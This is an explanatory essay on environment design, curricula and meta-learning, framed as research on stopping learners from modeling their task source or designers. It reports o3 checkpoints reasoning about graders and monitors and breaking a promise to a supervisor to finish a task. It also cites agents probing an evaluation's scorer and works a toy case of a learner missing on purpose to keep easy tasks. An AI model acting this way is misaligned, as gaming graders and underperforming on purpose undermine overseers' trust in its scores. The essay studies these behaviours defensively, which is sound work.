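# Generator populations, randomization and curriculum hiding as ways to make a learner's task source less worth modeling

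## What is a task source, and why keep a system from modeling it?

A task source is everything that determines which tasks a machine-learning system receives during training: the programs that produce the tasks, the schedule on which they arrive, and the people who designed both. Developers choose tasks for a purpose, and their choices leave patterns in the tasks. A system can score better by learning those patterns and, in principle, by learning about the developers themselves, even if knowledge of the developers is useless for the work they are training it to do. Some AI safety researchers consider knowledge of people hazardous in itself, and several existing training methods might make it less worth acquiring.

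### A maze example

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained a system to find its way across a grid to a goal while it could see only the cells near it. The system is the learner. Each maze is a task, made up of a starting point, a goal and a set of blocks. A generator is any process that produces such tasks, whether a fixed sampler, a program, a neural network or a person. A generator that chooses mazes in response to the learner's performance is a teacher, and the sequence of mazes it presents is a curriculum. Domain randomization does without a teacher: a program draws the positions of start, goal and blocks at random from a fixed range, whatever the learner's results. (Much of the literature calls the learner a student or an agent, and a single task a level.)

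Regret is the gap between the best possible score on a task and the learner's score. If the best route through a maze earns 0.9 and the learner earns 0.3, the regret is 0.6. If blocks wall off the goal, both scores are 0, and so is the regret. A teacher that looks for high regret therefore gains nothing from impossible mazes, which would be the best choice for a teacher that only tried to lower the learner's score. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), most work in the field maximizes regret. Nobody can compute the best possible score for many complex tasks, so the methods rely on estimates.

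### Environment design as a game

Dennis and colleagues named the general problem unsupervised environment design. Developers supply an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the blocks. A teacher sets the parameters, and the learner trains on the result. Formally, a teacher is a function

$$\Lambda: \Pi \to \Delta(\Theta^T)$$

where Π is the set of policies the learner could have (a policy is a rule for choosing actions), Θ is the set of parameter settings, T is the number of time steps, and Δ(Θ^T) is the set of probability distributions over sequences of settings. The sequence matters only where parameters change while a task is running; in the maze they stay fixed.

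This function takes the learner's current policy as input, so the tasks can depend on that policy. Domain randomization is the special case where Λ returns the same uniform distribution for every policy. Dennis and colleagues matched each kind of teacher to a classical rule for decisions under ignorance. Domain randomization corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely. A teacher that minimizes the learner's score corresponds to the maximin rule, and one that maximizes the learner's regret corresponds to minimax regret.

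*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) describes the same framework as a game. The teacher picks tasks that maximize some utility, and the learner maximizes its expected score on them. If the teacher's utility is constant, it has no reason to prefer any task, and the game reduces to random sampling. The paper's own teacher favors tasks with high learnability, which equals p(1 − p) for a task with success rate p. Learnability is zero for tasks the learner always or never solves and highest for tasks it solves half the time. A language model then uses the learner's success rates to write the code for new game worlds. In Craftax, a survival game with a procedurally generated world, this raised the learner's mean score by 17% over the strongest competing method.

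Domain randomization remains a serious option. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) lists robotics and the magnetic control of fusion plasmas among its successes. However, it rarely produces structured tasks, since blocks placed at random seldom form walls. In the 2020 maze experiments, learners trained on random grids solved none of their trials in two difficult hand-designed mazes, while learners trained with PAIRED, a method that uses a regret-seeking teacher, solved 40% and 18%. Adaptive teaching can therefore improve results substantially, but each new maze then carries some information about how the source responds to the learner.

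### What a learner might represent

The easiest thing to learn about a task source is its distribution of tasks. If the goal is in the top right corner of most training mazes, a learner that goes there first will score well without knowing why the goal is there. This habit is useless or harmful on the reference distribution (the tasks the developers intend the learner for) if goals there can be anywhere in the maze.

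A learner might instead represent a rule that reacts to what the learner does. Suppose a teacher sends more mazes with long corridors whenever the learner fails in one. A learner with some memory of earlier tasks could then predict the next maze from its own recent results, without any concept of a person or a purpose.

Designer modeling means representing the task source as an agent with purposes. A learner that assumes somebody built a maze to train navigation could infer that a route to the goal exists. If it also inferred that the designer was preparing a warehouse robot, it could expect shelving and narrow aisles in later mazes. Randomizing tasks does not rule out designer modeling, because somebody chose the range that a domain-randomization program samples from.

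These three representations lead to different behavior when the source changes. A learned distribution stops working if the goals' locations shift, and a learned rule stops working if the teacher is replaced. A model of the designer can stay accurate through both changes if her purposes stay the same. It also covers more than the mazes, including what she is likely to check or overlook. While the source stays constant, all three can produce the same behavior, so a high training score doesn't show which one a learner has.

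### The argument from independent audit

The main argument for ignorance comes from Kumar and Garrabrant, then researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. They imagine developers who ask an advanced AI system to design the mass transit network of a new city. The developers first run the system in a sandbox on invented city data, then on stranger data. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. On this view, whether the developers should go ahead depends on how the system arrived at designs they approve of, because designs that work and designs that people approve of overlap only in part. If the system has a lot of information about transit and none about its reviewers, their approval is good evidence of quality, since the system could not have aimed at approval separately. If it has a model of its reviewers,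 part of what makes the design look good may come from that model.

Kumar and Garrabrant make this point using mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. A model of people raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and human judgment, which the audit relies on. They compare this to a student who prepares from past tests instead of the material. The higher the student's score, the less reliably it reflects knowledge of the subject.

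Keeping the system ignorant would not make the audit fully independent. Developers who reject a flawed design will debug the system and try again, and over many rounds this selects for outputs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker than optimization inside the system, because it operates less often. They also argue that a software bug that reversed the sign of an objective would do less harm if the objective concerned puzzles than if it concerned human preferences, and that a system with a good psychological model of people is better placed to exploit their mistakes.

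The task source matters because a system can learn about it from the tasks. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who designed them. They consider an AI that trains in a procedurally generated virtual world much less likely to form models of people than one that trains on human text and video. Their concern is with human models in general, but it applies especially to designers, who often belong to the organization that will later audit the system.

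They do not present the case as decisive. A useful task is hard to specify without any reference to what people want, and modeling people may be the best route to good performance in many domains.

Another reply is that developers who insist on keeping a system ignorant of its judges give up human oversight of its reasoning. For some tasks, a program can judge the results alone, for example by checking whether the learner reached the goal. But every method of judging the reasoning that led to those results seems to involve human judgment. Feedback on reasoning therefore carries a great deal of information about the judges, and a system that trains on it will tend to learn about them. Without that feedback, developers lose a chance to correct a system that reaches right answers by a dangerous route.

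How much they give up depends on the task. Feedback on reasoning might multiply the information a system gets about people when the task is physics, but it adds very little when the task is marketing, which already requires a model of people. Those who favor keeping the system ignorant can answer that an overseer will find it easier to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people than to tell innocent thoughts about people from manipulative ones. That advantage depends on tools for inspecting a system's reasoning, and it may not last, because a capable enough system with goals of its own would have reasons to study people whatever tasks it was trained on.

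The conflict seems milder for task sources than for human models in general. Developers can conceal how they choose tasks and still read the learner's reasoning, as long as what they read doesn't affect its rewards or its next tasks. If it does, the learner can pick up information about the developers' judgments from its training.

Strict ignorance is unlikely in a language model anyway, because it learns about people from ordinary text. Filtering that text might help. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from pretraining data, which caused a 7,000-fold compute slowdown in learning medicine for their largest models. But medicine is a fairly distinct subject, while information about people runs through almost everything people write, so the result may not carry over. Measures that act on the task source aim for less. They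 leave the knowledge in place and try to reduce the benefit of using it, which is roughly the extra training score a learner can earn by modeling the source.

### Evidence from graders

Recent experiments show systems modeling a close relative of the task source, the grader, which scores their outputs. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) follows part of the reinforcement learning (training by reward) behind the o3 model, before any safety training. As training went on, the model wrote more often in its reasoning about how it might be scored or monitored. On alignment evaluations, the rate at which it said it was probably in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning does not explain the wider trend. In a scenario about falsifying logs, the model mentioned oversight and scoring more often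 while its reasoning stayed about the same length.

A model's written reasoning may not show what drives its behavior, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed the model's beliefs and measured how its behavior changed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. A late checkpoint from the o3 training run broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the first set of documents and 9% after training on the second. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Neither checkpoint had undergone safety training,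 so these results do not describe a released product. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic finding that steering its model Claude Fable 5 away from its internal representation of the grader lowered the model's training reward, which suggests that the representation had contributed to that reward.

Outside the laboratory, METR judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents in a July incident seemed mainly motivated by understanding how an evaluation's scorer worked.

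These findings make it plausible that a capable learner will represent a process behind its training and act on its beliefs about that process. They don't measure designer modeling, because they concern the grader that sets the score rather than the source that sets the task. Højmark and colleagues caution that a system that correctly predicts its grader can score as well as one that does what its developers intend, so training on a broader set of tasks may not distinguish between them. This caution applies to any remedy based on variety.

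### Four measures

Developers have four main ways to make a task source less worth modeling:

- They can draw tasks from many diverse generators, so that knowing the habits of any one of them helps less.
- They can mix randomly drawn tasks with those a teacher chooses, so that part of the curriculum does not depend on the learner's record.
- They can conceal the statistics of the curriculum, such as how often each kind of task appears.
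- They can use a teacher only during training, so that a model of the teacher has no further use afterwards.

No published experiment appears to test any of these measures against designer modeling. Researchers could test one directly by borrowing the method of Højmark and colleagues. They would train two learners, one with the measure and one without, then change what each believes about the designer and compare how much their behavior shifts.

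The closest work has other aims. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomizes the reward instead of the task, to counter reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in the grading. It leaves out a random share of the grading criteria at each training step, about 30% or 50% in its experiments, and restores the full list for evaluation. Other research does the opposite and gives the learner more information. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), the learner's current checkpoint reads its own validation results and proposes the settings for its next round of training tasks. One variant also gives it details of the reward design.

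The evidence on all four measures is therefore indirect. It comes from studies of robustness, multi-agent learning and in-context learning (a model's adaptation to material in its current input without changing its weights). These studies were not designed to test whether a learner represents a designer.

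## When does modeling the task source pay?

### Defining the payoff

The benefit of modeling a task source is the difference between two scores. Write J(π, S) for the average score that a policy π earns on the tasks of a source S, and π_ref for a policy suited to the reference distribution. The payoff from modeling the source is

$$\text{payoff}(S) = \max_{\pi} J(\pi, S) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, S)$$

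Both terms are scores on the training tasks, so a policy that achieves the full payoff may do worse than π_ref on the tasks the developers care about. The maximum is taken over all policies, including those that remember earlier tasks and plan ahead.

Three abilities can contribute to the payoff, and adding them one at a time splits it into parts. Let J_fixed be the best score of a policy that brings the same expectations to every task and picks the best action under them. Let J_context be the best score of a policy that also updates its expectations from earlier tasks, but still chooses each action for the current task alone. Then

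$$\text{payoff}(S) = \underbrace{(J_{\text{fixed}} - J_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{prior fitting}} + \underbrace{(J_{\text{context}} - J_{\text{fixed}})}_{\text{source identification}} + \underbrace{(\max_{\pi} J - J_{\text{context}})}_{\text{influence on the source}}$$

where J_ref is short for J(π_ref, S). Prior fitting means absorbing a generator's habits into the weights as fixed expectations. Source identification means working out from the current context which generator produced the task, and what state that generator is in. Influence on the source means acting so as to change which tasks come next. If the source reacts to the learner, the middle term can be negative, because a policy that does its best on every task may bring harder tasks on itself.

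### Two boxes

A prize lies in one of two boxes. The learner opens one box and scores 1 if it finds the prize and 0 otherwise. On the reference distribution, the prize is equally likely to be in either box, so every strategy has an expected score of 0.5 and π_ref needs a tie-break. We break the tie by taking π_ref to be the even-handed learner, which opens each box with probability 0.5. Its expected score is 0.5 whichever box holds the prize.

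Suppose the generator chooses the left box 90% of the time. A learner that always opens the left box scores 0.9, so the payoff is 0.4. This payoff comes entirely from prior fitting, and the learner needs no memory to get it.

Now suppose there are two generators, one that puts the prize on the left 90% of the time and one that puts it on the right 90% of the time. The developers pick one at random for each long run of tasks. Across all runs the prize is in each box equally often, so a learner with fixed expectations scores 0.5 on average. A learner with memory can do better. If the first prize is on the left, the left-favoring generator is in use with probability 0.9, and the next prize is on the left with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Over a long run the learner's average score approaches 0.9, and this time the gain of 0.4 comes from identifying the generator.

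A teacher might instead place the prize in whichever box the learner did not open last time. A learner that always opens the left box would then miss every time after the first task, while the even-handed learner would still score 0.5. A learner that alternates between the boxes would find the prize every time once the pattern has started, a gain of 0.5 over the even-handed learner. This is also source identification. The learner's last choice determines where the next prize goes, but the learner has no reason to steer the placement, since both locations are equally easy to predict.

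Steering the task source raises a learner's score when some tasks are easier than others. Suppose a teacher presents tasks in blocks of ten. In an easy block, the boxes are made of glass, so the learner can see the prize. If the learner takes all ten prizes, the teacher moves on to a block of opaque boxes filled by a fair coin, then returns to glass. If it misses any, the teacher repeats the easy block. An honest learner scores 10 and then, on average, 5, which is 0.75 per task. A learner that deliberately misses one visible prize in every block stays with the glass boxes and scores 0.9 per task. The extra 0.15 comes entirely from influencing which tasks the teacher presents.

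When a fair coin sets the task and the boxes are opaque, every policy scores 0.5. Memory, planning and knowledge of the designer don't change that score, so modeling the task source has no benefit.

### What an ideal opponent leaves to exploit

A perfect opponent would also use the fair coin. Suppose the teacher gains a point whenever the learner misses, which makes the game zero-sum. If the teacher places the prize on the left with probability q, the learner's best reply earns the larger of q and 1 − q. The teacher minimizes this by setting q to 0.5. The learner can guarantee itself 0.5 by opening each box with probability 0.5. Neither side can then gain by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

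The same reasoning holds for every zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. Let x be the learner's strategy and y the teacher's, either of which may involve randomizing. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that the game has a value v and an equilibrium (x\*, y\*) such that

$$J(x, y^*) \le v \quad \text{for every } x, \qquad J(x^*, y^*) = v$$

Even a perfect model of the teacher cannot raise the learner's score above v, and the learner can score v without a model by playing x\*. If the teacher draws each task afresh from y\*, earlier tasks carry no information about the next one and the learner's actions do not affect it, so source identification and influence are worth nothing. Prior fitting is worth v − J(π_ref, y\*). This difference is zero in the box game, but it can be positive elsewhere if y\* contains many tasks that are rare in the reference distribution and that π_ref does badly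 on.

A source that leaves more than this to exploit must be out of equilibrium. It may be biased, like the generator that favors the left box. It may lag, like the teacher that responds to the learner's previous choice instead of anticipating the next one. Or the two sides may keep adapting to each other without converging.

The third case is easy to miss in summary statistics. Suppose the learner always opens the box where it last saw the prize, and the teacher always uses the box the learner last left closed. If both start on the left, they cycle through the four combinations of choice and location in a fixed order. The prize is in each box half the time and the learner wins half the time, exactly as at equilibrium. Yet the sequence is predictable, and a learner that switched to alternating between the boxes would win every task. Developers therefore cannot conclude from balanced frequencies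 that modeling the source would not help the learner.

### Why regret-based teachers need not be at equilibrium

The theory behind regret-maximizing teachers describes a game of this type:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta} \text{Regret}(\pi, \theta)$$

According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, if the teacher and the learner reach a Nash equilibrium and the rewards meet certain conditions, the learner can solve every solvable task. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that training is unlikely to reach this equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues proved their result for a game over a finite set of deterministic policies, where the minimax theorem applies. In practice, PAIRED trains neural networks by gradient steps, and its objective is neither convex in the learner's parameters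 nor concave in the teacher's. The theorem therefore does not apply, and no general result guarantees that training converges.

The teacher's estimate of regret can also be wrong. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) explains that PAIRED estimates regret by training a second learner, the antagonist, and subtracting the first learner's score from the antagonist's. If the antagonist is poor at one kind of maze, the teacher will underestimate the regret there and present too few such mazes, which to the learner is the same as any other bias in the task source.

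Sometimes a learner cannot eliminate its regret. Monette and colleagues give the example of a task scored from 0 to 1 on which no policy can exceed 0.7, because the learner cannot see enough. Its regret never drops below 0.3, so a regret-seeking teacher may keep presenting the task long after the learner has stopped improving. The same problem arises with the two boxes. Somebody who knew where the prize was would score 1, so the even-handed learner has a regret of 0.5 on both tasks, and no policy can bring the larger of the two regrets below that. A teacher that picks the task with the highest regret then faces a tie. In equilibrium it must randomize evenly, but randomizing does not increase the regret it obtains, and a program that always breaks ties the same way will put every prize in the same box.

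Regret and score also differ when the learner can affect later tasks. Suppose the best route earns 0.9 in one maze and 0.4 in another. If the learner's regret is the same in both, a regret-seeking teacher ranks them equally, but the learner earns 0.5 more in the first. This does not change the learner's best policy when the choice of mazes is fixed. Over a whole curriculum, however, a learner that could steer the teacher toward mazes with high best scores would earn more without lowering its regret. The zero-sum argument therefore does not rule out influence on the task source.

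Monette and colleagues propose a teacher that does converge. It keeps a probability for each task in a fixed, finite set and learns much faster than the learner does. A bonus for spreading its probability across tasks keeps it from settling on the single highest-scoring one. When tasks are scored by regret, they prove that training reaches a point where neither side can improve much by small adjustments. This is weaker than a full equilibrium, because a very different policy, such as one that remembers the teacher's earlier choices, might still score higher. The proof does not extend to learnability scores. Their method beat earlier ones in two of three test environments, though its practical version drops some of the theoretical assumptions because they hurt performance. No one has measured how much a learner gains by modeling such a teacher.

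### Why training with memory rewards source identification

Identifying the task source can benefit a learner only if training can find a policy that does it. Memory-based meta-learning, a common kind of training, is well suited to finding such a policy. It trains a network with memory on many related tasks, so that the network learns to adapt to a new task without changing its weights. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* why this produces behavior that looks like Bayesian reasoning.

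The procedure has five steps. The training program resets the network's memory, draws a generator θ at random from a prior distribution P(θ), and lets that generator produce a sequence of observations x₁, x₂ and so on. The network predicts each observation from the ones before it, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error. The network never sees θ. From its position, given the past observations x_{<t}, the next one arrives with probability

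$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{\theta} P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})\, P(\theta \mid x_{<t})$$

and each new observation shifts the weight on each generator according to Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid x_{\le t}) \propto P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$$

A network can learn these updates from its training samples, so nobody has to program them. In 1,000 runs of the two-box game, split evenly between the two generators, the first prize is on the left in about 450 runs from the left-favoring generator and 50 from the right-favoring one. In those 500 runs, the second prize is also on the left about 405 + 5 = 410 times, or 82%, the same figure that Bayes' rule gave above. A network that matches the frequencies in its training data will therefore predict as if it had calculated which generator was probably at work.

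Ortega and colleagues observe that hiding the generator's identity forces the network to use its past experience. If the program labeled each run with its generator, the network could read the label and ignore the history. Withholding labels therefore increases the reward for working out the source, which complicates any attempt to conceal how a curriculum works.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) lists two of the assumptions behind this account: the network must be expressive enough to represent the optimal predictor, and training must converge fully. How often the memory is reset also matters. If developers clear it after every task, a learner cannot carry evidence about the source from one task to the next, and only prior fitting remains. If the memory spans many tasks, as in a language model with a long context, the learner can use that evidence.

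Developers can also produce this effect unintentionally. Ortega and colleagues show that a system with finite memory, trained on one endless stream from a single generator, must keep returning to some memory state. Each stretch between two returns acts as a separate training run, with the generator's state at the start serving as θ. They add that developers cannot easily control what the system learns this way, and describe the possible side effects as an open problem in AI safety.

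### How closely trained networks match the theory

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) reported the first detailed test in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks (repeated choices between two options with unknown rewards), all simple enough for them to calculate the optimal policy. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents, and ten training runs converged on the same behavior.

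Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' internal workings, treating each agent as a machine that moves between memory states as inputs arrive. One machine simulates another if the second machine's states can be mapped to the first's in a way that preserves transitions and outputs. The optimal agents simulated the trained networks well, but the networks sometimes simulated the optimal agents poorly, probably because the networks kept more information than they needed. For example, an optimal predictor of coin tosses only counts heads and tails, so it reaches the same state after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, while a network may store the two sequences differently.

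More recent work found that the match fails on some harder tasks. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeated the simulation test on tasks that included some with hidden states that change over time. In one task, one arm out of ten gives a reward of 5 and the rest give 1. An eleventh arm gives no more than 1, but the exact amount identifies the good arm. Networks trained on reward alone learned to pull the eleventh arm first but did not use its information consistently. Networks with an added module that predicts upcoming observations and rewards learned the optimal policy, and their internal states came closer to the optimal agent's.

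Information about the hidden state was available and valuable, but learners trained only on reward still did not fully use it. A large incentive to use such information therefore does not guarantee that a learner will. The result also suggests that learners are more likely to use it when their training objective includes prediction. Language models are trained on prediction first, although Kuo and colleagues did not test any.

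*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes tests for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, in which researchers can calculate the correct answer and the network cannot have memorized it. A 2025 follow-up, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, reports that when small transformers had to infer a random pairing of symbols, with about 3.6 million possibilities for ten symbols, the uncertainty of their predictions was within 0.1 bits of the optimum on average. In a second test, they tracked a hidden state that changed over time, with an error below 0.05 bits. This test is closer to a curriculum, where the generator in use may change without notice.

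Identifying a source can take very little evidence. In the two-generator game, each prize on the left multiplies the odds of the left-favoring generator by 9, and each prize on the right divides them by 9. Ten tasks from that generator typically include nine prizes on the left and one on the right, which puts the odds at 9⁸, or about 43 million to one. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) proves a general version for regression tasks. When prompts come from a mixture of task types, the optimal predictor's uncertainty about the type shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, leaving only the difficulty of the task itself. The proof assumes that the examples are independent once the task is fixed, so it does not cover a teacher that reacts to the learner.

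In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) studied how a network stores such an inference. They trained small transformers on sequences such as rolls of biased dice, where each die is a separate hidden task. Each die acquires its own direction in the network's internal state, called a task vector. Partway through a sequence, the state is approximately an average of these vectors, with weights close to the correct Bayesian probabilities. The network represents unfamiliar dice with a separate, nearly perpendicular set of directions, which appears only if training was varied enough. If larger learners have the same structure, developers could read off which generator a learner currently infers. The method has limits, since the pattern broke down for sequences of nested brackets, whose history has no compact summary.

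None of these studies set out to examine designer modeling. The hidden variable was the bias of a coin or the location of a reward, and nothing in the tasks had goals. The studies support the claim that training with memory can produce source identification, at least in small networks on simple tasks, but they do not show that any network represented whoever chose the tasks.

### When purposes predict better than frequencies

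A learner that attributes a goal to the task source can predict which tasks would serve that goal. This helps when the source reacts to the learner's new behavior in ways the learner could predict from the goal but not from past task frequencies. If the source ignores the learner, accurate task frequencies are just as good for prediction.

Suppose a learner has opened the left box a hundred times, and the prize was in the right box every time. Three sources fit this record equally well: a fixed sampler that always uses the right box, an adversary that gains whenever the learner misses, and a trainer that keeps the prize on the right until the learner reliably opens that box. If the learner now opens the right box, the sampler will leave the prize there, the adversary will move it, and the trainer will leave it for a while and then start a new lesson. The learner can't tell from the past tasks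 which of these will happen, because it never opened the right box. With other evidence about the source's goal, it could tell in advance.

After enough attempts on the right, a statistical learner would catch up. The advantage of modeling the task source is therefore limited to behavior the learner has not tried, and its size depends on how much untried behavior there is. Two boxes offer very little. In the maze environment, however, every weight update produces a slightly different policy, and a teacher that maximizes regret reacts to each one. Past maze frequencies therefore reflect what was hard for an earlier policy. A learner that represented the teacher's goal could estimate which mazes are hard for its current policy and expect those.

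The standard theory of task inference does not cover this situation. In *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019) assume that the hidden task stays fixed for a whole episode. They show that what a learner should believe about the task then depends only on what it did and what happened, not on the policy that chose its actions, so they can train on data from older policies. The result can still hold if the source reacts to the learner's visible actions, provided that the learner's memory includes them. It fails if the source reacts to the policy itself, for instance by testing it on tasks that the learner does not remember. The correct predictions for the same history can then differ between stages of training.

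*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) is the closest theoretical treatment. It takes from game theory a distinction between Nature, which has a probability for each of its moves, and players, which have preferences but no given probabilities. It classes uncertainty about a player's choices as ambiguity, where the probabilities are unknown, rather than risk, where they are known. On this view, a teacher with a goal is a player, and a learner that treats the teacher as Nature will go wrong when the teacher has reason to change its moves.

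However, their own training method shows how far a learner can get without any concept of a player. They made the environment respond to the learner's valuations, so that an outcome o became more or less likely according to the value V(o) the learner placed on it:

$$\rho(o \mid a, V) = \frac{1}{Z}\, T(o \mid a)\, e^{\beta V(o)}$$

Here T is the original probability of the outcome after action a, Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and β sets the strength and direction of the response. For small β, the learner comes to value an action at roughly its average outcome plus β times the variance. If an action originally yields +1 or −1 with equal probability, setting β = −0.5 reduces the chance of +1 to about 27% and the action's average value from 0 to about −0.46. A learner in this environment becomes cautious about uncertain outcomes, as if it expected somebody to work against it, but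 it only has to learn the altered frequencies. A designer's reactions can shape a learner's habits in the same way, without the learner representing the designer.

A learner could acquire a model of purposes in two ways. On the Bayesian account, its hypotheses are the generators it met in training. It would have reason to form the idea of a goal if many of those generators pursued the same goal by different means, since one goal would then summarize many separate reactions. A language model can also get the idea from its pretraining text. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues is consistent with this second route, because descriptions of preferences changed the model's behavior without any new record of rewards, although the experiment concerned a grader, not a task source.

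A learner that models the trainer's purpose can also do worse than one that only counts frequencies, if it attributes the wrong goal. In the example with a hundred prizes on the right, a learner that mistakes the trainer for an adversary will open the right box once, find the prize, and expect the next one on the left. The next prize will also be on the right, so the learner will miss a prize that counting would have found.

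## Does a population of generators stop a learner from fitting one of them?

Two generators with opposite biases can remove everything a learner would gain from fixed expectations. In the two-box game, a learner gains 0.4 from prior fitting when the generator picks the left box 90% of the time. Adding that generator's mirror image and using both equally often, as in the earlier example, cuts the gain to 0.

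If the second generator instead favors the left box 80% of the time, the prize is on the left in 85% of tasks. Always opening the left box then scores 0.85, so the payoff is still 0.35. In general, if generator i puts the prize on the left with probability p_i and supplies a share w_i of the tasks, then

$$\text{payoff from prior fitting} = \left| \sum_i w_i\, p_i - \tfrac{1}{2} \right|$$

The payoff depends on whether the biases cancel, and having many generators does not guarantee that they do. It also depends on how often the developers use each generator. If they use the left-favoring generator three times as often as its opposite, the prize is on the left 70% of the time and the payoff is 0.2.

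Adding generators helps when their biases are independent. Suppose each generator puts the prize in its favored box 90% of the time, and a separate coin toss decides which box each one favors. The average payoff is 0.4 with one generator, 0.2 with two, 0.15 with four and about 0.1 with ten, and it keeps falling roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their number. Now suppose the generators have a common origin that gives each one an 80% chance of favoring the left box. The prize is then on the left 74% of the time on average, and the average payoff stays at 0.24 or more however many generators the developers add.

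Real tasks have many features, and the generators' biases have to cancel in every feature a learner could use. Two maze generators might place goals at opposite ends of the grid and still both avoid dead ends. The designer's habits are probably the hardest to cancel, because every generator she builds may share them.

### The robot that leans into an absent wind

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on populations of this kind, using simulated robots, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020). They wanted controllers that keep working when a robot's mass or friction differs from the values in the simulator. An existing method trained the controller against an adversary, a second network that acts as a teacher by making the physics harder. The adversary disturbs the robot's movements and receives the negative of the controller's reward.

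They explain the weakness of a single adversary with a robot that is learning to walk east while the adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the adversary settles on north wind, the robot learns to push north against it, then keeps pushing and may fall over when the adversary is gone. Adding random noise to the adversary's force does not solve this. With little noise the robot can still counteract the wind, and with a lot of noise it learns that gusts cancel out on average. Neither amount of noise prepares it for a strong, steady wind that could come from either side.

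Their algorithm starts with one learner and n adversaries, all with random weights. For each run it picks one adversary, with equal probability for each, and that adversary disturbs the robot until the run ends. After a batch of runs, the algorithm updates the learner on all of them and each adversary only on its own. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta} \min_{\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,\, a_t + \alpha\, \bar{a}^i_t) \right]$$

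where θ stands for the learner's weights and φ_i for those of adversary i. At time t the robot is in state s_t, the learner chooses action a_t, and the adversary adds its own action ā, scaled by a strength α. The factor γ^t discounts later rewards. Limits on both actions let an adversary push at most a quarter as hard as the learner.

This objective does not reward the adversaries for differing from each other. To produce variety, Vinitsky and colleagues relied on random starting weights, noise in training and the adversaries' own incentives. For example, once the robot can cancel a north wind, an adversary gains by blowing from the south. The researchers expected all adversaries to turn out the same in a problem with only one way to fail.

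### Swapping adversaries between training runs

Vinitsky and colleagues tested whether learners had fitted their own adversaries by swapping adversaries between separate training runs. Learners trained with a single adversary scored well against it but very badly against the adversary from any other run, so their training scores did not reveal the problem. Learners trained with three adversaries did about as well against unfamiliar ones as against their own. This swap is the closest existing measurement of prior fitting to a generator, although it compares one policy on two sources, while the payoff defined earlier compares two policies on one source.

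Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that weaker adversaries could produce the same pattern. They answer that the learners also did better in tests with changed physics and no adversary. They tested three standard simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. The validation tasks varied torso mass and overall friction. The holdout tasks set the friction of individual body parts to the highest or lowest value in the range. The table gives average rewards over ten training runs.

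| Robot and tasks | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1182 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 | 2662 |
| Hopper, holdout | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| Half-Cheetah, validation | 5659 | 5593 | 5912 | 6323 | 3864 |
| Half-Cheetah, holdout | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant, validation | 6336 | 6349 | 6432 | 6438 | 6743 |
| Ant, holdout | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

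The gains were large for Hopper, moderate for Half-Cheetah and slight for Ant, where one adversary did as well as five on the holdout tasks. The Hopper gains were also uneven. On five of the eight holdout tasks, training with three adversaries produced rewards between 2,080 and 2,240, well above domain randomization. On the other three, it produced about 600, hardly more than training with no adversary, while domain randomization stayed near 1,700. One likely reason the population covered only some kinds of change is that the adversaries could only add to the robot's own actions, and a force on the joints cannot imitate every change in friction.

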